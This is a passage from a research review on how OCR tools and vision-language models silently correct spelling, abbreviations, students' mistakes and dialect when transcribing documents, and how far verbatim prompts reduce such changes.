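| A word cut off by damage or left unfinished: "Philad" | Philadelphia | Forbidden | Allowed if the editor marks the added letters |
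| A word split between lines: "exe-" / "cution" | execution | Forbidden | Usually allowed |

Joining split words is the least harmful of these changes, and users often want it. In *Beyond Traditional OCR*, Narbona and Ros worked on old Spanish newspapers and told a model to join words hyphenated at line ends but keep old accents, such as "fué" for "fue". The organizers of the post-correction competition joined the halves before scoring, so their results don't show what the systems did with split words. In the Russian example above, GPT-4o kept the hyphen.

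Hyphens can still distort a comparison between models. Levchenko's pages average about 28 lines and 143 words, or roughly 1,000 characters. If seven lines on a page ended in a hyphen and a model dropped them all, its CER would rise by about 0.7 points, nearly half the gap between Gemini and TrOCR.

Vesalainen and colleagues fed their models one line at a time, partly to stop them from joining words across lines, but some lines then began with half a word. One started "tarded not the execution", presumably the end of "retarded", and Qwen wrote "seemed not the execution". For "ward to assert", perhaps from "forward", it wrote "used to assert". The paper presents these as examples of a model favoring plausible language. They also show that, instead of correctly completing a word that is cut short, a model may replace it with another that reads well enough to escape notice.

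Models often invent text where damage has removed the original. Gardella and colleagues instructed their models to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable on the Uruguayan microfilm. For a patch with no recoverable text, most of the models instead wrote plausible words, which differed from model to model.

Abbreviations matter most in medieval Latin, where scribes shortened about half of all words. Historians generally want these expanded. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, trained recognition models to expand abbreviations as they transcribed English court records, using 4,029 lines from 193 cases. Their best recognizer got 82% of words right, which rose to 88% after Gemini 3 Pro corrected its output. So a recent general model can be useful when expansion is the aim.

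They also tried TrOCR, which got about as many words right as their older type of neural network but fewer characters. They attributed the lower character accuracy to TrOCR's "over-willingness to guess", which made it harder for a person to work out the correct reading from a wrong one. In the English book test, however, TrOCR was the more literal of the two models. How literal a dedicated OCR model appears therefore depends largely on which model it is compared with and what it was trained to produce.

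Kovács and Luger (2026), in *Reading the Registers of Honorius III without Manual Line Transcription*, show that the training text strongly affects how a model handles abbreviations. They trained models on the letters of a thirteenth-century pope, using transcripts in which scholars had expanded the shortened words. Their basic model misread abbreviated words no more often than words written in full (14.4% against 15.0%).

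The scribes often gave only the initial of a person's name, and the scholars had supplied the rest from their own knowledge 303 times. A model trained on these transcripts wrote "Berengarie" where the page had only "B.". Kovács and Luger then changed the training text to keep initials as the scribe wrote them, and compared the new model's output with the manuscript on the 31 test lines that contained such initials. The word error rate on those lines fell from 13.3% to 9.2%, and the character error rate from 10.1% to 5.0%. Measured against the scholars' expanded version, the overall word error rate rose slightly, from 12.5% to 12.8%, because the model no longer supplied letters that weren't on the page. Thirty-one lines is a small sample, but the change in behavior is what one would expect.

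Abbreviations can also be expanded in a separate step, like the two-step normalization described earlier. *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025) gives a language model a transcript of fifteenth-century court records that keeps the abbreviations, and a list of conventions to follow. For example, the model must always write "et" for an ampersand, and always "predictus" ("aforesaid") rather than the classical "praedictus".

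These Latin systems expanded words because someone had asked or trained them to. Researchers have largely not measured how often a general-purpose VLM expands words unasked. Gardella and colleagues told the models in their prompt not to correct or expand abbreviations, but didn't count how many the models expanded anyway.

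## Children's, learners' and dialect writing

Some readers need a transcript to keep the writer's mistakes and nonstandard forms. They include teachers marking spelling tests, specialists looking for signs of dyslexia, researchers studying which verb endings learners of English leave out, and linguists recording a dialect. They can't use the transcript for these purposes if a model has corrected the text. Correction matters less in an eighteenth-century sermon, where most readers can still use the transcript for what they wanted if a model changes "publick" to "public".

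Silent correction makes the most changes to the work of writers who depart furthest from standard spelling. Gold, Laarmann-Quante and Zesch (2023), in *Recognizing Learner Handwriting Retaining Orthographic Errors for Enabling Fine-Grained Error Feedback*, compared transcripts of German schoolwork that kept the pupils' spelling with transcripts of the same work that corrected it. The two versions differed more for fifth-graders than for ninth-graders, and more for pupils at comprehensive schools than for those at the academic *Gymnasium*. A model that corrected the same share of everyone's misspellings would therefore change the younger and comprehensive-school pupils' work most, and would make the groups look more alike than they are. Outside transcription, *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) reports that VLMs answer questions about struggling students' mathematics less well than questions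 about other students' work.

### Screening children for dyslexia

Researchers at the University at Buffalo were building software to screen schoolchildren for dyslexia, which affects reading and spelling, and dysgraphia, which affects writing. Children with dyslexia often spell words as they sound or write letters backwards, so the software has to detect those errors. At first, its AI model corrected the children's spelling and grammar, erased faint handwriting and strengthened stray marks (University at Buffalo, 2026).

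The team responded by building recognizers for children's writing. *From Scribbles to Text* (Rangasrinivasan, Sumi and colleagues, 2026) describes one, E-TrOCR, which adapts the TrOCR model from the English book test. The researchers trained it first on general handwriting and then on more than 1,800 lines by elementary school pupils. To discourage correction, it generates single characters instead of words or pieces of words. Its alphabet of 220 symbols lets it record reversed and upside-down letters. The researchers report that it significantly outperforms the best existing handwriting recognizers, though better overall accuracy doesn't prove that it keeps more misspellings.

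The larger alphabet lets the model record a backwards "s", which ordinary type lacks. Without it, even a perfectly literal model would have to output a normal "s". Working letter by letter gives only limited protection against spelling correction, because a model that has learned English will still predict an "s" after "becau". The ByT5 model in the medieval experiments also works in letter-sized units, and it still moved scribes' spellings toward the classical standard. Training on transcripts that keep the children's mistakes probably matters more.

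### A recognizer that keeps misspellings

Gold and colleagues show how to build and score such a system, using an older kind of recognizer. Their example is a handwritten "dounut", whose first letter could be a "d", or a "c" followed by an "l". Someone who looked only at the shapes might read "clounut", and someone who corrected the spelling would write "donut". To transcribe the word as "dounut", a reader has to use the intended word to identify the first letter, but ignore the intended word when reading the third letter, "u".

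The team first needed reference transcripts that kept the errors, so they transcribed 1,350 pages of the German schoolwork. A companion paper, *Preserving the Authenticity of Handwritten Learner Language* (2023), sets out their rules. Transcribers had to switch off automatic correction in Excel. They recorded both letters where a pupil had written a capital and a small letter on top of each other, perhaps unsure whether the word took a capital. Two people who transcribed the same 91 pages agreed on about 98% of the characters.

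The recognizer itself estimates how likely each letter is at each point along a line, and then searches a dictionary for the words that fit best. With an ordinary dictionary, it has to turn every misspelling into some correctly spelled word. Gold and colleagues therefore added misspellings that German pupils were likely to make, such as "komen" for *kommen* ("to come") and "Walt" for *Wald* ("forest"), with up to two errors in a word. This enlarged their combined dictionaries from about 50,000 forms to almost 16 million. They scored the results on the 91 pages, against transcripts that kept the pupils' spelling:

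| Dictionary | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 34.7% |
| Words from children's books | 11.3% | 29.6% |
| The same, with misspellings | 10.0% | 30.1% |
| Words from the pupils' corrected texts | 12.4% | 31.3% |
| The same, with misspellings | 9.9% | 29.0% |
| Both sources, with misspellings | 9.0% | 25.9% |

The ordinary dictionaries produced more correct words than using no dictionary, but also more wrong letters, as one would expect if they replaced misspelled words with dictionary words. Adding misspellings lowered the CER both times. Gold and colleagues didn't test the two sources together without misspellings, so some of the gain in the last row may come from the larger vocabulary. The rates cover all words, so they don't show what share of the misspellings was transcribed as written.

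A system like this, with millions of misspellings to choose from, may also make the opposite mistake and misspell a word that the pupil spelled correctly. A teacher would then mark an error that isn't on the page.

### Students' mathematics

When a model corrects a pupil's sum, it does the same damage to the work as when it corrects spelling. Corrected sums are easier to measure because a sum usually has one right answer, but they fall outside the definition of silent normalization because they are not changes of spelling.

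*OmniHandwritingOCR* (Guo, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested 13 systems from 2024 and 2025 on 77,572 images of handwritten English, Chinese and mathematics. The researchers collected 31,396 of these images themselves, from Chinese compositions and more than 6,000 mathematics answer sheets. A team of over 50 people prepared the reference text for the new images and kept misspellings and miscopied numbers, so a transcript that corrected a mistake counted as wrong. The best system overall, Qwen3-VL-8B, had a character error rate of 30.9%.

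That figure gives little information about correction. Guo and colleagues give examples in which Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B fixed students' mistakes, but they don't count such corrections. They say that error rates above 100%, such as DeepSeek-OCR's 154.8% on single-line formulas, are consistent with invented or excessive text. But a rate that high requires a lot of added text, and fixing a student's mistake usually changes only a few characters. The rates are also higher than they would be on ordinary handwriting, because the researchers chose public images that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had read badly.

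Seong, Liermann and colleagues (2026), in *When VLMs 'Fix' Students*, tested 15 VLMs on FERMAT, a set of handwritten school mathematics with planted errors, and devised a score that deducts points for correcting the errors. Its ranking of the models differed considerably from that of BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping word sequences. GPT-4o lost many points for its corrections, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most faithful. Human experts preferred the new score's judgments to BLEU's, by 55% to 39.5%.

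### Bugs in handwritten programs

A simpler approach is to count the repairs. Islam, Doumbouya and colleagues (2024), in *Handwritten Code Recognition for Pen-and-Paper CS Education*, introduced such a test for computer programs. They wanted students with little access to computers to write code on paper, photograph it and run it. A transcription system that fixed a bug on the way would give the answer away. They therefore collected 11 handwritten Python programs with known logical errors, most of which they wrote themselves, and counted the programs that each system repaired:

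| System | Characters wrong (55 programs) | Buggy programs repaired (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, a commercial OCR service | 30.2% | 0% |
| Azure, then GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 5.3% | 9% |
| Azure, then GPT-4 with a three-step prompt | 8.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4V, reading the image directly | 6.0% | 5% |

In the two middle rows, a separate program also restored the indentation before GPT-4 corrected the text. The three-step prompt instructed GPT-4 to fix recognition errors and then undo any repairs it had made to the logic or the indentation.

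The 9% comes from one program, whose writer wanted to test whether a number was odd but wrote `number / 2 != 0`, which divides by two, instead of `number % 2 != 0`, which takes the remainder. GPT-4 supplied the "%". The three-step prompt avoided this repair only because it kept Azure's misreading of the slash as a "1". The 5% for GPT-4V would be about half a program, which the paper doesn't explain. The count also leaves out repairs to indentation, although indentation is part of a Python program's logic and the system fixed it in one of the published examples.

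These models are obsolete, and 11 programs are too few for a reliable rate. But inserting known errors and counting how many the models correct is a sound design, and researchers have since applied it to arithmetic problems on a much larger scale.

### Wrong sums and newer models

In *DiploMat* (November 2026), Kawakatsu and Ishiyama built equations from digits that people had written with electronic pens. Each false equation has one wrong digit, as in 37 × 9 = 533, where the right answer is 333. They counted a transcript as a repair if it gave exactly the true equation. They asked the models for a transcription and didn't mention mistakes.

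Some repairs will happen by accident, because a model may simply misread a 5 as a 3. To estimate how many, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama replaced the plus, minus or times sign with a triangle, so that the digits no longer formed a sum, and recorded how often each model confused one digit with another. If a model misread a 5 as a 3 once in 300 times, for example, 900 readings of equations like the one above should produce about three accidental repairs. They then calculated:

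repair ratio = observed repairs / expected accidental repairs

A model met their standard if the ratio was above 2 even at the bottom of its 95% confidence interval. Each model read 300 false equations three times. These are five of the 13 results:

| Model | Repairs expected by accident | Repairs observed in 900 readings | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.7 | 72 (8.0%) | 19.5 (9.1–32.6) |
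| Gemma-4-31B | 2.4 | 30 (3.3%) | 12.7 (4.6–38.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0 | 31 (3.4%) | 7.7 (3.7–15.3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.6 | 11 (1.2%) | 6.8 (2.1–28.1) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.9 | 10 (1.1%) | 3.5 (0.8–7.5) |

Nine of the ten open models met the standard, as did GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol did not, but it made almost as many repairs as Opus, and it misread digits too rarely for the test to be conclusive. Luna's 3.4% is probably too low for its usable answers, because it produced an equation in the expected form for only a third of the true equations.

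Poor handwriting doesn't explain the repairs. Two people who didn't know which equations were false read 53 and 57 of 60 as written, and none of their misreadings gave the true equation. The ten open models made 431 repairs. In 218 of these, the model had correctly read the digit it changed every time it saw the digits without the operator and equals sign. When asked to copy the same equations from typed text, these models repaired at most 0.7% of them.

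False equations also caused other errors. Opus copied 94.3% of the true equations exactly but only 83.4% of the false ones. That gap is about nine times Opus's repair rate, so most of the additional errors were not repairs.

On photographs of the FERMAT solutions, the ten open models replaced a wrong number with the right one in 7% to 32% of readings. They wrote a different wrong number, equally distant from the one on the page, only three times in total. This suggests that few of the replacements were accidents, though the researchers don't consider the comparison reliable enough to settle the question. A worked solution may also give a model more clues to the right number than a single sum does. These errors were planted too, so the rates for students' own mistakes could differ.

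Repairs of this kind matter most when software grades the transcript. If 200 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the open models' repair rates on the clean equations would let 2 to 16 of them pass as correct. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini a solution containing "3 + 2 = 6". The model corrected the error in one of three runs, so the student's mark could have depended on which run the grader used.

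Ordinary misreadings, by contrast, tend to lower grades. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, had models transcribe 513 homework solutions from a university course on electrical circuits. Gemini 3 Pro made at least one error in 38% of them and GPT-5.1 in 72%. The researchers didn't separate corrections from misreadings, but they found that recognition errors mainly made students lose marks they deserved. Rechecking the solutions that lost marks improved the grading, but it can't catch a student's mistake that the model corrected if the solution then received full marks.

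### Dialect in documents and speech

Pupils are usually trying to write the standard language, but people who write in dialect often aren't. "We was" may be a slip by one writer and normal grammar for another. If a model changes it to "we were", readers lose the evidence they would need to tell which it was.

The normalizing model for Old French similarly replaced regional spellings that it was supposed to keep. The same could happen to modern dialects, because models learn mostly from standard text, in which "very" is far more common than "varry", the form a servant uses in *Jane Eyre*. A famous novel would be a poor test, however, because a model may have memorized its dialect spellings and could reproduce them faithfully while still correcting an unpublished letter in the same dialect.

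Speech recognition is a limited comparison because a recording has no spelling to preserve, so someone has to decide how to write the words down. Swiss German has no official spelling, and its speakers generally use Standard German for formal writing, so developers often train recognizers to produce Standard German. "Mir sind geschter z Bärn gsi" ("we were in Bern yesterday") then becomes "Wir waren gestern in Bern". This changes the tense as well as the sounds, since Swiss German has no simple past. The result is closer to a translation than a transcription, and is reasonable to offer if users know that.

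A model that changes African American English into standard English is translating, which a user who asks for a transcript has not requested. "She be working" means that she works regularly, while "She working" means that she is working now. A recognizer that outputs "She is working" for the first sentence changes its meaning, which could matter in a witness statement. The recognizer may also have misrecognized an unfamiliar accent, and word error rate doesn't distinguish that from a correction.

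### When teachers want the corrected version

Some people who work with learners' writing prefer transcriptions without the mistakes. Gold and colleagues accept that misspellings are unnecessary for studying a pupil's vocabulary or the coherence of a text, and may get in the way. Islam and colleagues left syntax errors in code, such as a missing colon, out of their test because teachers often teach those by showing the correction. A student who only wants to check whether a program works may also prefer that the model add the colon.

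These are good reasons to produce a corrected version, but not to discard the literal one. The original transcribers of the German schoolwork corrected the spelling because they were studying other writing skills. When Gold and colleagues later wanted to study the spelling, they had to go back to the scans and transcribe 1,350 pages by hand. Producing a corrected version from a literal one takes much less work. Gold and colleagues wrote one program that converts their literal transcripts into training data for recognizers and another that produces continuous text without the crossings-out, and they suggest that the second could also correct the spelling. A teacher with both versions can show a pupil what changed and explain why, while a teacher with only the corrected version first has to find the mistakes on the original page.

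## Whether a verbatim instruction prevents correction

If a model corrects spelling because it wasn't told not to, a clear verbatim instruction should stop it. Someone typing up an old letter for a friend may tidy the spelling for the same reason, and will usually stop if asked for an exact copy. But if the corrections come from the expectations about language that the model uses to read a page, an instruction can only make them rarer, because the model still needs those expectations to read.

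An instruction to preserve spelling doesn't prevent every correction. In earlier tests, Humphries told Gemini 3 Pro to retain spelling errors, and Gardella and colleagues told their models to preserve the spelling, but the models still corrected some words. These tests had no comparison run without the instruction, so they don't show how many corrections it prevented. Even if it prevented some, that wouldn't fully establish why models make corrections, because models follow instructions imperfectly in general and occasionally fix incorrect sums even when copying typed text.

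### One long document, with and without the instruction

The most detailed comparison is the DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* from 2026. The consortium, which works on accessible formats such as braille and digital talking books, tested whether AI tools could convert a long PDF without editing the text. It used the 317-page final report of the public inquiry into the April 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia.

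DAISY first compared a conversion by Gemini 3.5 Flash with the text stored inside the PDF. The comparison covered 1,404 blocks of prose, about 70,000 words, and excluded tables and paragraphs under 100 characters. The two versions differed in 3.34% of words, but most differences came from faults in the stored text, such as "COvID" for "COVID". DAISY therefore checked the remaining differences by eye against the printed page.

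Gemini itself made only four changes. It corrected "theme" to "them" in "enable theme to provide" and "came" to "come" in "would came back". It also changed Mi'kmag'ki, a name for the homeland of the Mi'kmaq people, to Mi'kmaq'ki, and the surname "Mae" to "Mac". The original prompt gave detailed directions about headings, footnotes and tables but never asked for an exact copy.

DAISY then added a verbatim instruction near the top of the prompt and reinforced it later on. It told Gemini to copy character for character and not to correct spelling, grammar, punctuation or word choice, even where the text was clearly wrong. It ruled out synonyms and standardized names, and listed the few changes that Gemini should make, such as rejoining words split at the end of a line. In five runs with this prompt, Gemini made between zero and two changes each time:

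| Run | Changes |
|---|---|
| A | came → come |
| B | came → come; Mi'kmag'ki → Mi'kmaw'ki |
| C | provided → provide |
| D | We'kopekwitk → We'rekopekwitk |
| E | None |

These counts mean little without the total number of slips in the document. There are at least four, because Marker, another tool in the test, corrected four: "theme", "came", "provided" and a "that" which should have been "than". Gemini corrected two of the four under the original prompt. Under the verbatim instruction, it corrected three of a possible 20 (four slips in each of five runs), or 15%. If the document has other slips that every tool copied, both shares are too high.

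A fall from 50% to 15% would be a large effect, but DAISY reports only one conversion with the original prompt, and a second might have produced two changes or six. The word "theme" is the best evidence that the instruction had an effect. Every tool that DAISY classed as based on a large language model corrected it, including Gemini with the original prompt, but Gemini copied it as written in all five runs with the instruction.

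DAISY concludes that the instruction made Gemini "safe on everything that matters" and reports in its results table that no run altered a name or place. This overlooks two of the five changes listed above. Mi'kmag'ki is a place, and We'kopekwitk is the Mi'kmaw name for the town of Truro. Anyone searching the converted document for either name could miss a passage.

### What the other tools did

DAISY counts nine tools, though its results cover eight, with two entries for Gemini. Two of the eight, Adobe Acrobat and MuPDF, extract the stored text without looking at the page. These are the results for those that read the page image:

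| Tool | Runs | Changes and errors that DAISY confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, original prompt | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, verbatim instruction | 5 | 0 to 2 per run |
| Marker | 7 | The same 7 changes in every run, plus misread letters in some |
| Mistral OCR | 5 | "Portapique" → "Portuguese" 3 to 5 times per run; "theme" corrected every time |
| Equalify Reflow | 5 | About 260 changed quotation marks per run; "theme" corrected every time; up to 3 paraphrases per run |
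| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | 5 | 8 to 12 errors per run, 5 to 8 of them towards likelier wording |
| ABBYY FineReader 14 | 1 per language setting | 7 misread accented or foreign letters, or 1 with French switched on |

Marker is a conversion program built on the Surya recognition models. Besides making the four slips, it changed the name "Michaella" to "Michaela", "Grammies" to "Grammie's" and "denturist" to "dentist". A denturist makes dentures, so the last change altered someone's occupation. Paying for Marker's more accurate mode made no difference to these seven changes. DAISY takes their regularity as proof that they come from the program's language model rather than its recognition stage. But a recognizer can also make the same mistake every time, as ABBYY FineReader does, so the regularity shows only that the changes aren't random.

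Mistral OCR, a commercial service built on a language model, repeatedly transcribed "Portapique", the community where the shootings began, as "Portuguese". In each run, it also shortened "Commr." (the document's abbreviation for "Commissioner") to "Comm." three times.

Equalify Reflow makes a first draft with other software and then has Claude edit each page against its image. It replaced double quotation marks with single ones throughout. It also reworded sentences differently in each run, changing "reading about the shootings" to "hearing about the shootings" in one and "firehall" to "firehouse" in another. One run changed the location of an event from Highway 4 to Highway 2. These errors go well beyond normalization, but the tool is meant to produce clean, readable text, and an editing step gives a model more opportunity to rewrite.

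ABBYY FineReader, the only traditional OCR engine in the test, kept the mistakes in the source that DAISY checked. When set to English only, it dropped accents, as in "Resume" for "Résumé". With French added, its only remaining error was "Utoya" for "Utøya".

DAISY's page classifies PaddleOCR inconsistently. The table lists it as OCR with no language model, but the text correctly describes it as a vision-language model, and Lee and colleagues classify the same version that way too. A reader who relied on the table would conclude that a system without a language model had changed "provided" to "provide" and "disserved" to "dissolved".

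DAISY gave the new instruction only to Gemini, so the test doesn't show whether it would have helped the other models. Some tools don't let users give such an instruction. For example, three of the five specialized models that Lee and colleagues tested run with a fixed prompt or none.

### Catching what remains

Gemini's remaining changes varied from run to run, which makes them easier to find. For each changed word, at least three of the five runs kept the printed form, so a majority vote among the runs would have removed all five changes. DAISY didn't try this, and it would require five conversions instead of one.

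Voting can't remove a change that appears every time, as Marker's did. Different models can also make the same correction, as with the 33 errors that Humphries's three models shared. In a reply to a reader of the newsletter Generative History, Humphries says that a fourth model, GPT-5.5, caught 15 of the 33. But adding it increased the number of words a person had to check from about 350 to about 800, which Humphries didn't think was worthwhile for such small errors.

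### A no-correction prompt on scrambled pages

DAISY's document had few slips, whereas the FaithC4 pages have dozens of altered words each. Lee and colleagues tested a no-correction prompt on the English pages with two small models. It warned that the document might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and told the model to transcribe everything exactly as it appeared without fixing any words. They also tried the same prompt with the models' reasoning mode switched on. The first column of figures is the word error rate on clean pages, and the others show how much the rate rose on altered pages, in percentage points:

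| Model and prompt | Clean pages | Scrambled | Look-alike letters | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, basic | 0.29% | 2.04 | 2.05 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no correction | 0.66% | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| The same, with reasoning mode | 0.29% | 1.21 | 1.52 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, basic | 0.25% | 1.48 | 1.63 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no correction | 0.34% | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning mode | 0.44% | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

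The no-correction prompt cut the added errors by 30% to 48%. Part of that reduction comes from a higher baseline, because errors on clean pages went up. If added errors are counted from the clean-page rate with the same prompt, as the table implies, Qwen3-VL-4B's total error rate on scrambled pages fell from 2.33% (0.29 + 2.04) to 1.73% (0.66 + 1.07). That is a 26% drop, compared with 48% for added errors alone. Across both models and all three kinds of alteration, total errors fell by 10% to 26%.

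Lee and colleagues suggest that the warning made the models more conservative on clean text. It might also have led them to produce misspellings that weren't on the page, but the researchers didn't categorize these errors. The result could also be due to chance. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-VL-4B's clean-page rate went back to 0.29%, although the model had the same instruction and wrote no reasoning.

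The experiment also provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps, because Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning blocks were empty too. In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, Humphries found that Gemini 3 Pro transcribed best at the minimum reasoning setting, scoring up to 75% better than at higher settings. Similarly, the two smaller Qwen models wrongly corrected more of the misspelled signs when they reasoned first.

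The basic-prompt figures come from the size comparison and differ from the paper's main results. For Qwen3-VL-4B on scrambled pages, that difference is larger than the 0.97 points by which the instruction lowered the error rate, so the figures are comparable only within the experiment. All six comparisons in the experiment favored the no-correction prompt, which makes a real effect likely even if its size is uncertain. The rates count every kind of error, so they don't show how many scrambled words the models restored to their original spelling.

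### Students' errors

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, a study of handwritten calculus, also compared prompts, but on a single example. GPT-4.1-mini had corrected a student's "3 + 2 = 6" in one of three runs. After the researchers added an instruction not to correct mathematical errors, logical errors or typos, the correction didn't recur in "multiple runs", but they don't say how many. A model with a one-in-three chance of making the correction in each run would make none in three runs about 30% of the time ((2/3)³ ≈ 0.30). That probability falls below 5% only with eight or more runs.

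Even with the instruction, the researchers found unwanted corrections, though in fewer than 2% of their samples. The percentage is out of all samples, including those with no mistake to correct. In one case, the student had written 3 with the exponent 4 − 1, and the model changed the exponent to 4 + 3 to match the formula in the question. The researchers recommend including the question in the prompt because it helps the model read messy handwriting, but it also shows the model what the student should have written.

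The figure also depends on what counts as a correction. When GPT-4.1-mini inserted parentheses that another student had left out, the researchers classed the transcript as almost perfect because it recovered what the student meant. A literal reading could have lost the student a mark. Their classification is reasonable for grading, but someone studying how students use notation would count the added parentheses as an error.

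### More detailed prompts for old Russian books

Levchenko compared three prompts. The simplest was a general instruction, in English, to keep the original "Old Russian orthography". A longer English prompt gave the book's title, year and place of publication and listed letters to preserve, including ѣ, і, ї and ъ. It also included an instruction to keep the original punctuation and capitals. The third prompt, in Russian, added that the book came from between the reforms of Peter the Great and 1918. It listed Church Slavonic letters, such as ѧ and ѡ, that printers of the period no longer used.

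The Russian prompt worked best, lowering the character error rate by up to 2 percentage points and the word error rate by up to 3 for several models, including both Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini changed less, and the longer English prompt sometimes made the results worse. Levchenko recommends describing the features of the period or writing the prompt in Russian. The Russian prompt differed from the English ones in both language and content, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Testing an English translation of the Russian prompt would have separated the two.

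The Russian prompt also clearly improved how well the models kept period letters (p < 0.001). The number of letters that were too old for the book fell from 0.23 to 0.13 per document, about 45%, but Levchenko found that this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.200). A difference at least that large would occur about one time in five if the prompt had no effect. The drop amounts to only ten fewer such letters per 100 documents, so a few unusual pages could account for it. Period letters appear many times on every page, which makes an improvement in keeping them much easier to detect.

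The figures show that the models sometimes inserted archaic letters even when told in the prompt that such letters were no longer in use. Levchenko infers that models have more trouble omitting wrong letters than keeping right ones, but the figures don't establish this, because a result can miss significance even when the effect is large.

### What the instruction should cover

A request to "preserve the original spelling" sounds clear, but a typist who received it would soon have questions. Does a slip of the pen count as the original spelling? Is a capital letter part of the spelling? The account-book line from the beginning, "Tom Smyth recd the publick money on Firday and were gone by noon", raises several:

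| Feature | What "preserve the original spelling" leaves open | A precise rule for a literal copy |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | Whether "Firday" is a spelling or a mistake | Copy them, even when they are clearly wrong |
| Names | Whether to match "Smyth" to "Smith" on another page | Copy each name as it stands in each place |
| Grammar and dialect | Whether "were" may become "was" | Change no word forms |
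| Capitals and punctuation | Whether they count as spelling | Copy them, and add none |
| Abbreviations | Whether to write out "recd" | Leave them unexpanded |
| Hyphens at line ends | Whether to join "exe-" and "cution" | Either join or keep them, but say which |
| Unreadable words | Whether to guess | Put a fixed marker in their place |
| Permitted changes | Whether there are any | List them and allow no others |

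Existing prompts cover different parts of this list. Serif and Hindermann, transcribing a fifteenth-century German manuscript from Basel, tell the model to reproduce the text exactly as it appears, keep its historical spellings and punctuation, and leave abbreviations unresolved. Humphries's prompt covers spelling errors, grammar, capitals and punctuation, but not abbreviations. *Generative History* reports that the errors all three models shared were mostly modernized spellings and abbreviations, so a line about abbreviations might be worth adding.

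A prompt can also rely on a technical term. *Impact of Iterative Fine-Tuning on Transcription Accuracy in Complex Historical Sanskrit Manuscripts* (2026) asks three recent commercial models for a "diplomatic transcription (OCR)". An editor would understand this term to exclude modernized spelling, but editors disagree about how much else the term covers, and a model has learned from their differing uses of it.

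*Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) used two prompts for students' handwritten answers, which treat unreadable words differently. One asks for the answer "exactly as written" but tells the model to skip any unclear word. The other asks for the model's best guess. If the model skips a word, the transcript doesn't show that anything is missing, while asking for a guess encourages the model to fill in whatever is most likely. The marker that Gardella and colleagues asked for, "[ilegible]", avoids both problems when a model uses it.

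Their prompt was also among the most complete, covering accents, capitals, abbreviations, dates and hyphens, yet the models still corrected misspellings. Its instruction to preserve spelling didn't explicitly include obvious mistakes, as DAISY's did. Whether that addition helps is unknown, because DAISY changed several things in its prompt at once. However well models obey it, a precise instruction also defines in advance what counts as an error, so that evaluators don't penalize a model for joining a split word when the prompt allowed it.

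A prompt may also work less well when the model changes. According to *Generative History*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a strict word error rate of 5.59% on Humphries's documents, compared with 4.42% for Gemini 3 Pro, though the two tests used slightly different settings. Claude Opus 4.8 also did worse than 4.7. An archive could check each new version before using it by testing it on a short set of pages with known misspellings.

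### Asking for both versions

Users who want readable text could ask a model for both a literal copy and a normalized one. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for using language models to build dialect collections, recommends keeping the original spelling, the normalized spelling and a record that maps one to the other. For each change, the record should give the rule, the linguistic reason and whether the change is reversible. Its example is the Gulf Arabic form "chinna", which becomes "kinna" in a standard spelling. This change loses information because someone who sees only "kinna" can't tell whether the original had "ch" or "k".

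The guidelines describe how to store the versions but don't test whether a model can produce them faithfully. DAISY, Lee and colleagues, and Levchenko each asked for a single transcript, so their experiments don't test this either. Asking for both versions might help if models correct spelling because they assume that readers want tidy text, since they could put the tidy text in a separate version. But if the model has already read "Firday" as "Friday", both versions will contain "Friday" and the record will show no change.

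The order of the two versions may also matter. Since a VLM's earlier output affects what it writes next, it seems safer to ask for the literal copy first. This would be easy to test on pages with planted misspellings, by comparing how many a model keeps when it writes the literal copy alone, before the normalized version, and after it.

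## Whether the cause is the language prior or training to be helpful

The Nova Scotia inquiry report contains the phrase "enable theme to provide", and Gemini transcribed "theme" as "them" until DAISY told it to copy exactly. Gemini's language prior may have outweighed the printed letters, making "them" the most likely reading. Or instruction tuning may have trained it to give people clean text even when the page has errors. More evidence supports the language prior, but much of it is also compatible with instruction tuning, and the two can act together.

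### Weighing the letters against the sentence

The odds calculated earlier for "Firday" follow a standard formula, which engineers used for speech recognition long before VLMs existed:

P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text)

The left side is the probability of a text, given the image. On the right, P(image | text) measures how well that text explains the shapes on the page, and P(text) is the language prior. The sign ∝ means that the two sides are proportional. Dividing the line for one reading by the line for another cancels the missing constant:

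P(theme | image) / P(them | image) = [P(image | theme) / P(image | them)] × [P(theme) / P(them)]

Suppose the letter shapes favor "theme" over "them" by 50 to 1, because there is an extra letter at the end, while the rest of the sentence favors "them" by 200 to 1. The combined odds for "theme" are then 50 × 1/200 = 1/4, or 4 to 1 in favor of "them". If sharper vision raised the first figure to 1,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 5 to 1 in favor of "theme".

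With the first set of odds, "them" is a sensible guess, because a reader who saw the word that poorly and knew the misprint was that rare would be right four times out of five. But the print in the report was clear, so a human reader would have had overwhelming evidence for the final "e".

The prompt can also change the result. If a warning about typos made the misprint ten times as likely in the model's predictions, the odds from the sentence context would be only 20 to 1 for "them", and the overall odds would be 2.5 to 1 for "theme". An instruction to transcribe verbatim can therefore work even if the model was never correcting the text to help the user.

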